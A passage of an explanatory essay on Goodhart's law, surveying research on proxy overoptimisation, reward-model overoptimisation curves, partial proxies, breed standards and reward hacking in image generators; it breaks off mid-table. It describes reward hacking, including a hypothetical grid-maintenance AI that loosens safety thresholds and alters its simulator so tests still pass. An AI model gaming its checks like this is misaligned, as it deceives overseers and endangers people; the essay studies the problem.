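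Quality recovers because a batch of 1,000 contains about ten flawed pictures. Each has the same 10 extra points, so the score ranks them correctly against one another, and the winner is the best of about ten. Its average quality is slightly below the 1.54 expected for the best of exactly ten, because the number of flawed pictures varies. The owner has to draw 1,000 pictures to do about as well as with 20. Without the flaw, the best of 1,000 would average 3.24.

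This is an extremal failure, since almost every score below 5 equals the quality, while almost every score above 5 overstates it by 10. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) ranks the options from lowest to highest score and plots the average true value at each rank. It proves that, in general, the winner's expected value can't change direction more often than this curve does as the number of draws grows. Here the curve rises over the bottom 99 per cent of pictures, drops sharply where the flawed ones begin, and rises again, which matches the table. The paper also shows that a defect confined to the top 1 per cent of scores has little effect until the number of draws approaches 100.

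The top scorer's expected quality never fell below 0, the average for a random picture. This holds for any distribution of error, as long as the error is independent of the value. A better picture needs less luck to win, so it has at least as good a chance of winning as a worse one. Selection can therefore waste effort, and selecting harder can undo earlier gains, but the owner can't do worse on average than by choosing at random. That would require errors that favour bad pictures, as in Arbital's example with the ten actions.

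### What the tails of the error decide

What happens in the long run depends largely on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as the goal plus an error. They calculate the correlation between measure and goal among only the highest-scoring options, and ask what happens as the selection becomes stricter. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when that correlation falls to about zero, so that further optimisation is useless, and *strong* when it becomes negative. Their main results assume that the error is independent of the goal:

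| Goal | Error | Correlation among the top scorers | Form of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Exactly zero once selection is strict enough | Weak |
| Normal | Normal | Positive, falling very slowly to zero | Very weak |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Negative, returning to zero in the limit | Strong |
| Power law with a thicker tail than the error's | Power law | Approaches 1 | None |
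| Power law with a sufficiently thinner tail than the error's | Power law | Negative, returning to zero in the limit | Strong |

In a *power law*, the likelihood of an error of size *x* is proportional to *x*^(−β), so very large errors are far more common than under a bell curve. A smaller β gives a thicker tail. The theorems require β > 3, and the one for a uniform goal also excludes β = 4. When the goal also follows a power law, with exponent γ, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give γ > β as the condition for the strong form. But their formula gives a negative correlation only if γ > β + 1. With β = 4 and γ = 4.5, for example, it gives a positive one.

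The correlation is negative because power-law errors overshoot by more, on average, when a picture needs a larger error to pass. Take β = 5, for which errors larger than some high level *x* average 4/3 of *x*. If the threshold is 10, a picture with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 10. If it passes, its error averages 13.3, and so does its score. A picture with a true value of 1 needs an error of at least 9. If it passes, its error averages 12 and its score 13, so the worse picture scores higher on average. An exponential error overshoots by the same average amount however large an error the picture needs, so the correlation is zero.

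When the goal is uniform and the error follows a power law, stricter selection first raises the expected goal and then lowers it to its value without selection. In the weak case, the goal levels off. In the normal case, it keeps rising, although its correlation with the measure disappears among the top scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this last outcome "benign". They use "strong" for a goal that falls to its minimum, which is a worse outcome than the one the earlier paper called "strong".

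Results that bad require the error to depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which worse options have thicker-tailed errors. The expected goal then falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, options with low true value tend to have large errors, so selecting for the measure drives the goal to zero, the lowest value it can take. The goal falls faster in this example when the error has a thinner tail, so tail thickness isn't a reliable guide to how badly selection will fail when the error depends on the goal.

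*Constructing Goodhart*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts by observing that if a proxy equals the true value plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, the noise is no reason to stop maximising the proxy. It then looks for harm in trade-offs between the features the proxy counts and those it ignores.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, investigated whether reward models have thick-tailed errors. When developers train a model against a reward model, they usually penalise the trained model for moving too far from its starting point. Kwa and colleagues proved that, if the errors have thick tails, some models can earn arbitrarily high reward despite this penalty while being no more useful than the original. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, but they warn that thick tails are common in other real-world quantities and could appear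 in future sources of reward.

### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

The best-known measurements of divergence in AI come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI. They measured how far a developer could optimise a language model's answers against a reward model before the answers got worse. Paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and called its score the "gold" score. They used this model to compare pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the results, and then optimised answers against the proxies.

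They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which indicates how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n selection it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.4 for the best of 10, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. Writing *d* for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection

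R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, in which training changes the model itself

Here α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends down. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n selection would peak at 1 when *d* is 2, or at the best of about 150 answers. By the best of 60,000 it would fall to 0.66, still above the starting point of 0. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to the best of 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to the best of 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped.

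Regressional error alone does not explain the curves. If the gold score and an independent error were both normally distributed, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score instead of declining. Gao and colleagues attribute the initial shortfall, which α captures, mainly to regressional error and the later decline mainly to extremal error. They thought their models were too weak to deliberately deceive a reward model, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that could.

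The gold score was also the output of a model, however, so the curves show how one model's score diverged from another's. Any mistakes the gold model made about human preferences would have counted as correct. If the proxies learned the same mistakes, the true decline could have started earlier than it does in the curves. The human preferences behind the gold model could also differ from what people have good reason to want, and the experiment did not measure that difference.

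OpenAI reported in the same year that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation could typically reach a divergence of about 10 before the true objective started to fall. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers would produce about the same divergence, so a moderate amount of optimisation was often safe.

### What later work has added

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's choices, although the judge in that study was another model, GPT-4. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the same rise and decline across training methods and model sizes.

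Besides a rise followed by a decline, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) explain these patterns by whether the best-scoring right answer outscores the best-scoring wrong one. The top score tends to come from the group with the higher average when there are few draws, and from the group with the wider spread when there are many.

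The same contest could take place between beautiful and ordinary photographs. Suppose beautiful ones score 6 on average with a standard deviation of 1.2, and ordinary ones score 5 with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the top picture of each kind is *a* standard deviations above the average for its kind, their scores are equal when 6 + 1.2*a* = 5 + 1.5*a*, so *a* is 3.33. It takes roughly 1,400 pictures of each kind for the top ones to be that far above average. With more than that, the top scorer is more likely to be ordinary, and with enough pictures it almost certainly will be. Unlike the flaw in one picture in a hundred, this difference in spread can make selection worse than choosing at random, because the error now depends on the picture's quality.

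More training data delays the decline, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the permitted divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, whichever is smaller. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold increase that raises the square root of the logarithm by only 40 per cent. Their formula fitted the peak scores very well, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. A model again supplied the true score in these experiments.

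Gui and colleagues did not need such a judge because their questions had checkable answers. Their public data covered 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers to each question. Accuracy seldom fell as the number of answers grew, and the clear declines were all in code generation. In a separate test on mathematics problems, they gave one reward model the answers without the question. Accuracy peaked at the best of 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at the best of 256. It did not clearly decline when they gave the same model the question too.

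Of these experiments, the one on creative writing is probably the most relevant to beauty. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained some judges to reason in writing before choosing the better of two stories, and others to give only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a reference judge on a fixed set of stories. But when both kinds of judge were used to train story-writing models, the models trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak quality in seven of eight matched comparisons, according to the same reference judge. In one comparison, the model trained with a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while its counterpart reached 961.

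A judge's accuracy on ordinary stories was therefore a poor predictor of how well it would hold up under optimisation. The comparison between the two kinds of judge is less certain, because Raychev and colleagues trained them by different methods and the reference judge was itself a verdict-only model, so it may have shared some of the verdict-only judges' biases. A limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. The reference judge was also trained on Reddit votes, so at best it measured popularity with Reddit users.

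Theorists disagree more about how much the failures seen so far reveal than about whether strong optimisation can fail. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed proxy for good outcomes will do far worse than one that acts at random, while an agent with suitably limited abilities does well. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, and that nobody can find in advance the point at which optimisation starts to fail.

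The evidence for a strong default is weak, because Kwa and colleagues found light tails and Gui and colleagues' data show few declines. The point about advance warning is better supported. Gui and colleagues proved that no finite set of answers can rule out a decline when selecting from a larger set. A flaw that affects one answer in 1,000 has about a 3 per cent chance of appearing in a set of 32, but it will almost certainly appear among 10,000 answers from which someone chooses the best.

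## When a partial measure makes things worse than doing nothing

If a score's errors are independent of the value behind it, picking the top scorer is on average no worse than picking at random. This may no longer hold when raising the score uses up time, money or attention that other valuable things also need. Even a score that is perfectly accurate about what it measures can then lead to a worse outcome than doing nothing.

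Economists found this problem in employment contracts. A factory that pays by the piece gets more pieces, but their quality may suffer if it is hard to check. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores likewise expected teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled employees who mind how much they work in total but not how they divide that work among tasks, so extra pay for one task draws attention away from the others. They proved that the best contract can be a fixed wage that ignores the measure, even if the measure is good and employees respond strongly to incentives. When a task is harder to measure, there is less reason to reward the tasks that compete with it for attention. This could explain why a newspaper pays a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. A fixed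 wage makes sense only if the reporter would do a reasonable amount of good work without a bonus.

### Limited resources and a partial score

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) replaced the employee with a machine that only pursues its score. They describe the state of the world by a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. More of any feature makes the world better, but limited resources make only some combinations possible. The machine's score is a proxy that depends on some of the features and rises with each of those. The machine can take any route through the possible states to make the proxy as high as it can go.

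In one example, the designers of a service that recommends content care about four features: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Each feature has a numerical level, and the true value is the sum of the four levels. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the levels can add up to at most 100. The best outcome is a level of 5 for each feature, for a total of 20.

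Suppose the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. The service starts with 2 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16, and no feature can fall below 0. The machine first uses spare resources to raise revenue and engagement to 3.74 each, which brings the total to 19.5. To raise them further, it has to take from diversity and well-being. It ends with 7.07 each for revenue and engagement, 0 for the other two, and a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of features as the proxy, and the total always ended up below its starting point.

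### Happiness without beauty

Neth simplifies the model to two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. The true value is *x* + *y*, neither feature can fall below 0, and the resource limit is

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20

Each extra unit of happiness or beauty takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best state therefore has equal amounts of both. Each uses 10 of the 20 units of resources, so *x* and *y* are both log₂ 10, or about 3.32, and the total is about 6.64.

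Now suppose that nobody can measure beauty, so someone maximises happiness alone. Starting from 3 of each, an optimiser that wasted nothing could move through these states:

| Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The first step uses up the spare resources, and every later step trades beauty for happiness. When happiness is 4 and beauty is 2, they use 16 and 4 units of resources. Lowering beauty to 1 frees 2 units, which raise happiness to log₂ 18, or about 4.17. The proxy goes up because it doesn't count the lost beauty. This trade is possible as long as any beauty is left, so a state with some beauty can't have the highest possible score.

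The same reasoning proves the general theorem. If the optimisation settles on a state where the proxy is at its maximum, every feature the proxy omits is at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could lower one of them slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes.

Each further gain in happiness also takes away more beauty than the last. Where happiness and beauty are equal, a small gain in happiness reduces beauty by the same amount. When happiness is 4 and beauty is 2, it reduces beauty by four times as much, and near the end by 19 times as much. Someone who cared about both would have stopped much earlier.

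Neth points out that the proof doesn't require the proxy to measure anything valuable, so it also covers proxies that merely correlate with the target, such as a photographer's number of followers. If time spent winning followers is time not spent taking good pictures, a photographer who maximises followers will spend no time on the pictures. Good photographers may have had more followers to begin with, but this trade-off destroys the correlation once somebody pursues followers hard enough.

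### Why the minimum need not be bad

These results suggest a short argument against maximising a partial proxy:

1. Maximising the proxy drives every unmentioned feature to its minimum.
2. It is bad for every unmentioned feature to be at its minimum.
3. Therefore, maximising the proxy is bad.

The theorem establishes the first premise but not the second. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the end state "may not even be suboptimal". Suppose a unit of happiness (*x*) takes the same resources as a unit of beauty (*y*), with *x* + *y* at most 5, but beauty counts double, so the true value is *x* + 2*y*. Maximising beauty alone gives no happiness and 5 units of beauty, for a value of 10. This is the highest possible value, so ignoring happiness does no harm.

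Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule out such cases with a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of value, the feasible states at least that good form a closed region of limited size, even when the features' lower limits are ignored. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. With the 2^*x* + 2^*y* limit, neither feature can exceed 4.32, so a state worth at least 6 needs at least 1.68 of each, and the region is limited in size.

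If some feature left out of the proxy can fall far enough, compactness holds exactly when every partial proxy can become arbitrarily harmful. For example, if beauty could fall to −10, maximising happiness would push beauty down to −10. This would add only 0.07 more happiness than stopping at a beauty of 0, and the total would be −5.68.

The first of Neth's two objections is that the theorem assumes features can fall very low, and perhaps they can't. In the original example, beauty can't fall below 0. Someone who starts with 2 each of beauty and happiness therefore improves their total from 4 to 4.25 by maximising happiness.

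The second problem is that Compactness fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose the true value is not *v* = *x* + *y* but 1/(1 + e^(−*v*)), which lies between 0 and 1. This doesn't change which states are better than others, so maximising happiness from 3 of each is still just as much a mistake. But every feasible state is now worth more than 0, even one with beauty a trillion below zero, so the region of states worth at least 0 is unbounded and Compactness fails. Because changing only the scale can change whether Compactness holds, Compactness doesn't identify what makes the proxy harmful.

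### Two conditions that work better

Neth proposes two replacements. One, *Minimal Balance*, is the condition that every feasible state with the highest true value has at least one feature that the proxy omits above its minimum. Maximising the proxy puts all the omitted features at their minimum, so it can't produce the best outcome. Neth compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed budget, where a good settlement wouldn't give nothing to everyone the proxy leaves out.

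The happiness and beauty example meets this condition, because the best state has 3.32 of beauty. But an outcome can fall short of the best and still improve on the present, as happens when happiness and beauty both start at 2. *Actual Balance* therefore compares outcomes with the present state. It holds when some unmentioned feature is now above its minimum and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. The most anyone can achieve with no beauty is 4.25, so Actual Balance holds when happiness and beauty are both 3, which is worth 6, and fails when both are 2, which is worth 4.

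If Actual Balance holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than they were. Actual Balance still allows some sacrifices. In another of Neth's examples, a university department maximises its number of publications. The department might gain by publishing many more papers of slightly less significance, but no number of papers would make up for having no significance at all.

These conditions also assume less about value than Compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on which states are better than others. That suits beauty, since people can often tell which of two pictures is more beautiful but not by how much.

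Actual Balance is stronger than the argument needs. The harm still follows if losing all the unmentioned features together is worse than the present. In an example with knowledge as a third feature, the true value is the sum of all three, and 2^*x* + 2^*y* + 2^*z* can be at most 20. The starting state has 2 of each feature and is worth 6. A state with no beauty but 3.25 each of happiness and knowledge is worth 6.50, and so is a state with no knowledge but 3.25 each of happiness and beauty. Both are improvements, so Actual Balance fails. But maximising happiness removes both beauty and knowledge, which leaves a total of only 4.17.

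Neither condition is a mathematical truth. Neth supports Actual Balance by suggesting that the world is already somewhat well-rounded and that things are the way they are for some reason. This is plausible for a good research department or a decent photography site, but much less so for one in such poor condition that almost any improvement in the measured feature would be worth the losses in other features.

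### The size of the loss

Neth also defines two measures of the harm. *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest achievable true value minus the true value after maximising the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* is the present true value minus that same quantity.

In the happiness and beauty example, the ideal loss is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.40 using unrounded figures, wherever the optimisation starts. The actual loss is 1.75 if happiness and beauty both start at 3, and −0.25, a gain, if they both start at 2.

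The ideal loss is also the most value that anyone should give up to find and maximise the true value instead of the proxy. If finding out how to measure beauty used up 1 unit of value, doing so would still be better than optimising the proxy, since it would leave 5.64 (6.64 − 1) and the proxy gives only 4.25. But someone who started with 3 units each of beauty and goodness would have 6 by leaving things alone, so measuring beauty would be worthwhile for them only if it used up less than about 0.64. Comparing only a crude measure with one that is harder to obtain can therefore leave out the best option, which is to optimise neither.

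### What the model leaves out

The theorem describes where optimisation ends, but doesn't specify how much pressure it takes to reach the harmful stage. In the table above, the first step was an improvement. Neth recalls the economist John Maynard Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, but thinks it foolish to hope that we will be dead before a proxy fails.

The model also omits uncertainty. Neth suggests treating each feature as an expected amount, in which case the results still hold. But this version can't represent someone who cares how features go together, such as someone who wants the happy people to be the ones surrounded by beauty.

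A more serious limit is that this result requires every feature to compete for resources. Suppose people can't be happy in ugly surroundings, so that happiness can never exceed beauty by more than 1. Someone maximising happiness would then have to look after beauty too, and would end with 3.74 of happiness and 2.74 of beauty, a total of 6.47, which is better than starting with 3 of each. So the danger of a partial measure depends partly on whether the things it omits compete with the things it counts or are necessary for them.

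Outside events can also prevent the minimum from being reached, and the optimiser may care about more than its score. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an AI system whose behaviour reflects partly the score and partly the designer's real aims. The same model could describe a photographer who has ten hours to divide between colour, which the site's program scores, and composition, which it ignores. Suppose the two matter equally and the quality of each is the square root of the hours spent on it. The best split is five hours each, for a total quality of 4.47.

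A photographer who cared only about the score would spend all ten hours on colour, for a total of 3.16. If the score and the photographer's own taste have equal influence, colour gets a weight of 1 and composition a weight of 0.5, so the photographer spends eight hours on colour and two on composition, for a total of 4.24. Composition gets too little time, but the total is only about 5 per cent below the best possible. Wang and Huang prove that some ideal loss, meaning a shortfall from the best outcome, is inevitable under their assumptions, but not that using the score is worse than not using it.

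They also argue that the problem grows without bound as AI systems get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools could need 55 checks, and 100 tools could need 5,050. If evaluators managed five checks per tool, they would cover 91 per cent of the checks for 10 tools and 10 per cent for 100. Coverage would fall, but that doesn't by itself make the distortion worse. If the photographer's work had 100 equally important qualities and the program scored one of them at the same rate as before, the loss would be about half of 1 per cent, because the other 99 would still get equal shares of the remaining time. The loss would be large only if that one quality earned a much bigger reward.

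### Counting everything but weighting it wrongly

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that putting every feature into the proxy may not be enough. It studies proxies that rise with every feature the target depends on but trade the features off at the wrong rates. Optimising such a proxy at least avoids pure waste, since it leads to a state in which no feature can be increased without reducing another. But some of those states may be very bad, and for each of them there is a proxy of this kind that leads there.

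One example is an AI system that runs a restaurant and whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the objective sets the wrong rate of exchange between the two, the system could serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

In the happiness and beauty example, a proxy that gave beauty a tenth of its proper weight would lead to a total of 5.05, which is better than ignoring beauty. With a twentieth of its proper weight, beauty would end up at exactly 0, so the owner would have achieved nothing by including it in the score. This is because the last bit of happiness requires giving up 19 times as much beauty, which the proxy still counts as a gain at that weight.

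Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that agree with the target almost everywhere. In their example, an AI system controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. A proxy might get the first three values exactly right but give the crash a 1. With 20 switches there would be about a million settings, and one such mistake would still lead a powerful optimiser to choose a crash.

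Cross and colleagues acknowledge that this shows only that terrible proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They expect that most natural proxies that passed a strict test would be well aligned. Their result is a reason not to treat a high rate of agreement as a guarantee.

### How much a safe proxy would have to contain

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a proxy would need for a very capable agent to optimise it safely. They consider objectives that reward outcomes rather than actions. The agent knows its environment and picks the plan that scores highest. Doing nothing, or acting at random, is fairly safe by comparison, because causing great harm takes skill.

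In one imaginary example, an AI system maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The system can therefore reduce outages by loosening the thresholds, and can alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes raise its score but also increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout, whereas a system that made random changes would get almost none of them accepted.

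The theorem gives a minimum for the number of bits of information about the designer's preferences that a safe proxy must contain:

bits ≥ (1/*p*) × [*t* log₂(*t*/*b*) + (1 − *t*) log₂((1 − *t*)/(1 − *b*))]

Here *t* is the lowest acceptable performance, and *b* is a benchmark close to what an agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary goal. *p* is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the single most attainable outcome if it tried.

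In the simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and *b* is the share that are safe. Suppose *b* is one in a million, *p* is one in a billion, and the designer wants at least an even chance of safety. The expression in square brackets is then about 9 bits, so the proxy needs at least 9 billion bits. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 9 billion choices. The number is so large because the agent can't reach most of the outcomes that the designer approves of. It may pass over a billion of them before it finds one it can bring about, and that one must also be safe.

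The real requirement could be far higher or far lower. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues guess that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. People's values do, since someone who objects to one blackout will object to most others. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes that all have the same value, and *p* is then the chance of reaching any outcome in the group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance might still be tiny, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. A broad group such as "the power stays on" should be much easier to reach than any exact sequence of events, and the requirement would fall accordingly. The theorem is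 therefore a strong argument against specifying preferences outcome by outcome, but a weaker one against learning general principles.

A proxy with very little information can still be useful if the agent is limited enough. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. They model a limited agent as one that starts from a set of harmless plans and favours those with higher scores, weighting each plan by e^(λ × score), where λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as λ grows it settles on the plan with the highest score.

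In a hypothetical set of 10,000 plans, 5,000 have a score and a true value of 0, 4,999 have a score and a true value of 1, and one has a score of 5 and a true value of −10. A random choice is worth 0.50 on average. When the optimisation pressure λ is 1, the average rises to 0.65, because the agent favours good plans and seldom picks the terrible one. At λ = 2 it falls to −2.87. Under the theorem's mild conditions, some proxy and some amount of pressure do better than acting without information. But the theorem doesn't give a way to find that amount, and in this example doubling the pressure makes the average much worse than that of a random choice.

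### Neth's dilemma

Decision theory advises people to maximise a utility function, and Neth asks which one they should use. A *broad* function accounts for everything that matters and might capture beauty or goodness, but nobody can write it down. A *narrow* function, such as one that counts only money, is easy to write down and use, but maximising it will eventually do harm if Actual Balance holds.

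Neth concludes that decision procedures based on maximising a fixed measure are often self-defeating in the long run. Neth's examples are cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. How often this happens depends on how hard people optimise their measures and how much they already have of what the measures omit. A charity that maximises the number of lives saved in a very poor region may be closer to the case that starts at 2 and 2, where even single-minded optimisation helps.

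To know whether optimising a partial measure would be worse than doing nothing, people need some idea of the features they couldn't measure, but they don't need the whole utility function. In the happiness and beauty example, they only need to judge whether they would prefer the world as it is to the happiest achievable world without beauty. Many people could answer that with some confidence, although none could write down a formula for beauty.

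## What happened when beauty scores were optimised

A model with two features can show how optimising one destroys the other, but not how often this happens. People have optimised looks by following written rules, opinion polls and scores from trained models, and some of the results are on record. Hardly anyone measured beauty itself, so much of the evidence compares one proxy with another.

### Dogs bred to a standard

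Kennel clubs publish a *breed standard* for each pedigree breed, a written description of the breed's ideal appearance. Show judges compare dogs with it, and breeders who want to win choose parents that come close to it. Bulldogs, French Bulldogs and Pugs are known for their flat faces. *Perception of dog health and attitudes towards BOAS grading among Danish owners* explains that a short snout leaves less room for the tongue and soft palate, which can then obstruct the airway. The resulting disorder, brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS), makes dogs breathe noisily and cope badly with heat and exercise, and in extreme cases it kills them.

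Breeders who select for flatter faces leave less room inside the head for breathing. That room is like the limited resources in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, and breathing is like a feature that the measure leaves out.

Ilska, McDonnell and Ladlow (2026), in *Quantitative genetic analysis of respiratory function and related traits*, analysed 4,301 results from an exercise test that the Royal Kennel Club and the University of Cambridge introduced in 2019. An assessor listens to the dog's breathing before and after exercise and grades it from 0 to 3, and a grade of 2 or 3 means the dog has BOAS. The test found BOAS in 18.9 per cent of Bulldogs, 15.6 per cent of French Bulldogs and 19.8 per cent of Pugs. These figures may be too low for whole breeds, because owners had tested only about one dog in 100 or fewer, mostly before breeding from them.

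Other methods give very different figures. According to *Demography and disorders of the French Bulldog population under primary veterinary care*, British vets had recorded BOAS in only 2.4 per cent of French Bulldogs, but researchers who measured dogs' airflow directly found at least some BOAS in 89.9 per cent. Some figures are low partly because owners often regard noisy breathing as normal for the breed.

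Bulldogs also die young. *Disorders of Bulldogs under primary veterinary care in the UK in 2013* (O'Neill, Skipper and colleagues, 2019) reports a median lifespan of 7.2 years, though this figure can't show how much of the harm comes from the face. *English Bulldogs in the UK* (O'Neill, Skipper and colleagues, 2022) links the breed's extreme shape to several serious conditions.

*Impact of Facial Conformation on Canine Health* cites a survey in which vets strongly disagreed that breed standards support dogs' health. Their most common suggestion for reducing inherited disease was to change the standards. The standards for all three breeds changed substantially in 2009, to discourage exaggerated features, but Ilska and colleagues say the effect on the dogs is unclear.

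One reason, their own records suggest, is that most breeders were not breeding for show judges. About 95 per cent of the French Bulldogs had no parent or grandparent that had done well at shows, and 56 per cent had coat colours that the standard doesn't recognise. The breeders were selling to buyers, who choose flat-faced dogs mainly for their appearance, so a healthier standard would have left much of the selection pressure in place.

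The mechanism is largely extremal, because selective breeding took these skulls far outside the range of most dogs. In 2020 the Netherlands tried to stop people breeding from dogs whose muzzle was less than 0.3 times as long as the rest of the skull. The average ratio is 0.16 for French Bulldogs and 0.11 for Pugs.

Whether this counts as proxy failure depends on the target. If people wanted dogs that looked good and breathed well, it does, because researchers have measured the dogs' breathing fairly directly and found it to be poor. But nobody has shown that the dogs became less beautiful. Nearly one in six dogs in the UK now has a flat face, so plenty of buyers like how they look.

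### A painting by majority vote

The artists Vitaly Komar and Alex Melamid used an opinion poll to decide what to paint. The Nation (1994) introduced it as the first scientific nationwide poll of what Americans want in art. A marketing firm ran the survey, according to Dia Art Foundation's *Komar + Melamid*, and the artists turned the results into a painting called *America's Most Wanted*.

The firm questioned 1,001 Americans. Image Object Text's *What would you choose?* (2012) reports that 49 per cent preferred scenes with lakes, rivers or oceans, and that the favourite size was about that of a dishwasher. FAD Magazine describes the finished painting as a landscape in the style of the nineteenth-century Hudson River School, in which George Washington stands beside a lake while a hippopotamus bellows in the water. Komar and Melamid later made paintings for about a dozen countries, and most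 resembled calendar landscapes.

The project was satire, not an experiment. In Rhizome's *The Most Wanted Paintings*, Michael Govan, then Dia's director, described the paintings as the artists' interpretation of a survey. No survey result required them to put Washington next to a hippopotamus. In The Attic's *ART BY POPULAR DEMAND*, Komar calls the project a collaboration with a "new dictator — Majority".

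The joke rests on a real fault in the method. The poll asked about colours, subjects and sizes one at a time, so the answers can't show which combinations people would like. Suppose half of all viewers want water in a painting and half want a famous person. If the two wishes are unrelated, only a quarter of viewers want both. With ten such features, about one viewer in a thousand wants all ten. Even that viewer may dislike the result because, as Moore pointed out, the value of a whole isn't the sum of the values of its parts.

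One visitor to the project's website complained that the survey would always confirm what its makers already believed. In a reply preserved by Rhizome, the artists said it had contradicted their beliefs, because they had expected Americans' tastes to be diverse. The majority preference also depends on who answers. Rhizome's *Web Survey Results* records that 40 per cent of people who took the survey online preferred modern art for their homes, 13 per cent preferred traditional art, and the rest liked both. Those answers would probably not have led to a Hudson River landscape.

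If the painting is a failure, it is closest to the extremal kind, since the respondents probably had no picture like this combination in mind. The poll measured what people said they wanted in paintings in general, not how much they liked this one, so it can't show whether their liking fell, let alone whether the painting was less beautiful than one the artists might have made without the poll.

### Vivid colours and broken rackets

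Researchers can study image generators more closely, because they can record many scores at every stage of training. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained a generator called Janus-Pro on several rewards and tracked how the others changed. In AI research, *reward hacking* means raising a score by exploiting its faults.

Hong and colleagues used three rewards. HPS was a preference model, GDino used an object detector to check whether the picture contained what the prompt described, and ORM was a model that checked whether the picture matched the prompt. They trained on each reward separately, and also on HPS and GDino together.

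Training on HPS raised HPS and the Aesthetic Score (another name for the LAION predictor), but lowered the scores for having the right objects and matching the prompt. Training on GDino or ORM raised whichever of the two was the reward, but lowered HPS, the Aesthetic Score and a measure of image quality. PickScore and two other general measures did not improve consistently under any reward. Combining HPS with GDino gave steadier, more moderate gains.

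The pictures changed in ways that fit the scores. The generator trained on HPS produced striking backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and adding GDino did not fix this. The generators trained on GDino or ORM made plainer scenes centred on the requested object. All the generators produced malformed objects and bodies, such as distorted tennis rackets, people with duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

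To find out why no reward had prevented this, Hong and colleagues put together 202 pairs of images. People had marked one image in each pair as free of such flaws and the other as flawed. The test was whether each score was higher for the flawless image:

| Score | Flawless image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
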